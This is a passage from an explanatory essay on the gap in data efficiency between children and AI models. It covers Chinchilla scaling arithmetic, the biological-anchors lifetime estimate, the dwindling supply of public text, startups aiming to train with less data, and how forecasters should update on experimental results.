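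Models trained on a single child's experience provide much less evidence about the abilities that matter most to forecasts. None has a two-year-old's vocabulary or reliable subject–verb agreement, and none has come close to reading or arithmetic. Success with motion is also weak evidence that such models will learn vocabulary, because each word meaning needs its own examples.

### Would a bigger network be enough?

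Some people think the data efficiency gap is mainly one of size, because an adult brain has more connections than most language models have parameters. *LLM catapult*, a proposal on the essayist Gwern Branwen's website, suggests that brains learn so well because they are far larger than their data seems to require and learn fast from a small, varied selection of it. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* likewise argues that most ways of closing the gap would take more computing than frontier systems use today.

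The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has a counterargument, which a commenter on that post summarises. It uses the formula that DeepMind fitted to its Chinchilla experiments:

loss = E + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>

In the formula loss = E + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, and E is the loss that no model can remove. A, B, α and β are constants, with α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. If a developer divides a fixed amount of computing between N and D in the best way, the parameter term A/N<sup>α</sup> is β/α, or 0.82, times the data term B/D<sup>β</sup>. An infinitely large network would remove the parameter term, so the data term could grow by a factor of 1.82 without increasing the loss. Because β is only 0.28, D could then shrink by a factor of 1.82<sup>1/0.28</sup>, or about 8.5.

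So even an infinitely large network would need more than a tenth of the data, while the gap between children and language models is at least a factor of thousands. The calculation applies to one training recipe, in which the network processes most of its text only once. A huge network that went over a small collection many times, as brains may do in sleep, could behave differently. But the calculation rules out closing the gap by keeping today's recipe and only adding parameters.

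### The lifetime anchor

Forecasters have also used human childhood to estimate how much computing AI training needs. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. It estimated how much computing it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. One of its estimates, the lifetime anchor, was the number of operations a brain performs between birth and adulthood. At 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second for about a billion seconds, or 32 years, the total is 10<sup>24</sup>.

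Cotra gave the lifetime anchor only 5% of the weight in her forecast. She put most of the weight on estimates that assumed machines using methods like those of 2020 would need much more computation than a person. The lifetime anchor was unlikely to be right because it assumes that a machine can learn as well as a child from a child's experience, so it depends on data efficiency even though it is measured in computing operations.

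Developers have since trained models with more computation than the anchor, but those models are not data-efficient. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train. The extra computation went into processing far more text. By Cotra's figure, the brain of a 20-year-old who has taken in 400 million words has performed about 1.6 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per word. That is nearly 4,000 times as many as the roughly 4 × 10<sup>11</sup> per token used to train Chinchilla. This comparison is very rough, since most of the brain's work has nothing to do with words and estimates of its computing power vary by orders of magnitude. Still, it fits the idea that the brain makes up for scarce data with heavy processing.

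Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to the whole approach in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, arguing that a machine will use computing so differently from a brain that the brain's total is a poor guide to how much the machine will need. In a 2022 update, Cotra moved her own median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040, partly because she had come to think that such AI might not need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do.

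The disagreement about computing affects whether governments could monitor data-efficient AI, as well as when it might arrive. Byrnes guesses that AI with human-level ability could run, and even train from scratch, on one consumer gaming GPU (a graphics chip). If *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* is right, data-efficient AI would instead need large data centres, which governments can find and inspect. Many proposals for international agreements on AI depend on monitoring large amounts of computing, which is why backslashN (2026) worries about Anthropic's figures in *backslashN's Shortform*, a set of notes on LessWrong. The single-child models can't settle the disagreement, because most of them are small but some needed hundreds of passes through their data.

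### How much text is left

Data efficiency matters to developers mainly because they cannot always collect more data. In *Will we run out of data?*, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues (2024) estimated that there are about 300 trillion tokens of public text written by people, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. These figures are adjusted for the quality of the text and for training on it more than once. They projected that developers would use up this stock between 2026 and 2032 if training sets kept growing as they had been.

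*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* puts the training sets of current frontier models at tens of trillions of tokens. A training set of 30 trillion tokens would be a tenth of the central estimate of available text. Training sets more than double every year, and at that rate they would reach the full estimate in about three years. Lin and colleagues cite the limited supply of good text as a reason to develop methods that learn from raw, everyday recordings.

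The strongest reply is that frontier models have kept improving anyway. One reason is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and trains on the attempts that succeed. Because the model produces its own training data, this method doesn't depend on the amount of text on the web. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of capabilities grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup began roughly when the large companies turned to reinforcement learning. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024, with entries up to late 2026), the blogger nostalgebraist sees the pace of progress doubling once at OpenAI, in 2024, and once at Anthropic, in late 2025, and suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning caused both.

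Synthetic data, text that models write for training other models, also extends the supply of training data. It does not make the whole process data-efficient, because the model that writes it learned from the stock of human-written text.

Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer quickly, as in mathematics and programming. It helps less where each attempt takes time in the real world, such as when a robot learns to fold laundry or an assistant learns how a particular office works. One commenter on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* expects scaling and reinforcement learning to produce AI that is very capable but slow to acquire deep new skills. If so, a shortage of text may not delay capable AI much, and data efficiency would mainly determine how quickly such AI could learn things nobody has written down.

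### Who is betting on less data

In the past two years several prominent researchers have said the gap is worth working on directly. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that today's models generalise dramatically worse than people. Investors have since put large sums into companies that hope to fix this.

| Company | Reported funding | Stated aim |
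|---|---|---|
| Flapping Airplanes | $180 million in January 2026, $1 billion in October | Train AI with far less data and computing |
| Core Automation | Seeking $500 million to $1 billion | Models that need 100 times less data and learn continuously |
| AMI Labs | About $1 billion in March 2026 | World models that learn from video and other sensory data |
| Flourish | Reported in May 2026 to be raising about $500 million | Brain-inspired AI that uses less energy |

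Flapping Airplanes, founded in San Francisco in late 2025, relies most openly on the comparison with people. According to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*, the company puts the data efficiency gap between people and today's models at a factor of 100,000 to a million, at the high end of the range Frank gives for language. It is considering new training objectives and perhaps a replacement for gradient descent, the procedure that trains nearly all networks. The Harvard Department of Statistics' *Asher Spector Featured in the Wall Street Journal* (2026) describes the company's aim as solving the data efficiency problem.

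Flapping Airplanes' explanation mixes data efficiency with computing efficiency. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* that co-founder Asher Spector expects demand for AI to outpace the supply of both chips and data. The company has been writing its own version of the software that runs Nvidia's chips, which would make computing cheaper but would not reduce the need for data. It has no product yet, so its $6 billion valuation reflects investors' hopes and is not evidence that it has a method for learning from little data.

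Jerry Tworek, the former OpenAI researcher who founded Core Automation, has a more modest and more easily checked target of a hundredfold saving in training data. That would cut a training set of 10 trillion tokens to 100 billion, still more than 1,600 times as many words as a child in one of Frank's most talkative homes hears by the age of five. A company could therefore succeed commercially without closing most of the gap.

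Academic groups are pursuing the same goal with much less money. Aw and colleagues present their model as a step towards AI that learns from limited, uncurated data, and the BabyLM and EgoBabyVLM competitions fix the amount of data so that entrants can win only with better methods.

### Which results should change a forecast

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that methods roughly like today's could learn a two-year-old's vocabulary from a child's amount of data. Suppose also that if this is possible, any one attempt has only a 10% chance of finding the right settings, and that if it is impossible, a flawed test will wrongly report success 1% of the time. (All these figures are invented.) One reported success should then raise the estimate to 71%, because success is ten times as likely if the forecaster's hypothesis is true. One failure should lower it only to 18.5%, and ten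 independent failures to about 9%.

The near-failure of the first models trained on BabyView should therefore change a forecast very little, whereas a single convincing success would change it a lot. A success would also need careful checking. If flawed tests showed success 10% of the time, a reported success would be equally likely under both hypotheses and should not change the estimate.

| Result | Effect on a forecast of child-like data efficiency | Reasoning |
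|---|---|---|
| A single-child model learns several hundred words and recognises the things they name in other homes | Much sooner | A known method would have done what now only a brain can do |
| Another group repeats the single-child result of the Zero-shot World Model on child S | Slightly sooner | It would show that the result is not a quirk of one child's footage, though only for motion, depth and objects |
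| Many kinds of model fail even with sound, touch and most of a child's day | Later | Missing data could no longer explain the failures, which would suggest that brains start with something the models lack |
| Frontier models go on improving after the text runs out | Little change | Capable AI would not need data efficiency, but the result says nothing about whether it is possible |

Developers also want to know whether a method that works with 100 hours of video still helps with a million hours. Suppose a new method scores 60% after 100 hours and gains 5 points with every tenfold increase, while a standard method scores 40% and gains 12 points (also invented). The new method is far ahead at a child's scale, but the standard one catches up at about 72,000 hours. Many methods with strong built-in assumptions may behave like this, because an assumption that makes up for missing data can limit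 the model when data is plentiful.

The published results only partly support forecasts of AI that learns from little data. On the lenient version of the test of short physical events, the Zero-shot World Model matched a public V-JEPA 2 model with about 2,000 times less video. The true saving may be much smaller, since nobody has reported how little video of that kind V-JEPA 2 would have needed for the same score. The Zero-shot World Model still improved when it trained on about 7,000 hours of more varied video, but nobody has published its score at a million hours. For language, the 2025 BabyLM comparison of a better-designed model with a standard one stops at 100 million words, about a hundred-thousandth of a frontier training set.

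The opposite pattern also occurs. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements do little or even harm in small training runs and help more as the runs grow. A competition limited to a child's amount of data would discard such a method. To tell the cases apart, researchers would have to train the new method and the standard one at several sizes, for example 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 hours, and report how many times as much data the standard method needs to match the new one at each size. If that ratio holds steady or grows, a forecaster can reasonably extend it to somewhat larger sizes. If it shrinks towards one, the new method is useful only where data is scarce.

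Forecasts would also need to include the amount of computation. Garrido and colleagues' V-JEPA learned from 128 hours of distinct video, but it did so by processing the equivalent of 30 years of video. A robotics company with few recordings might accept that trade, but a company with plenty of video and too few chips would not.
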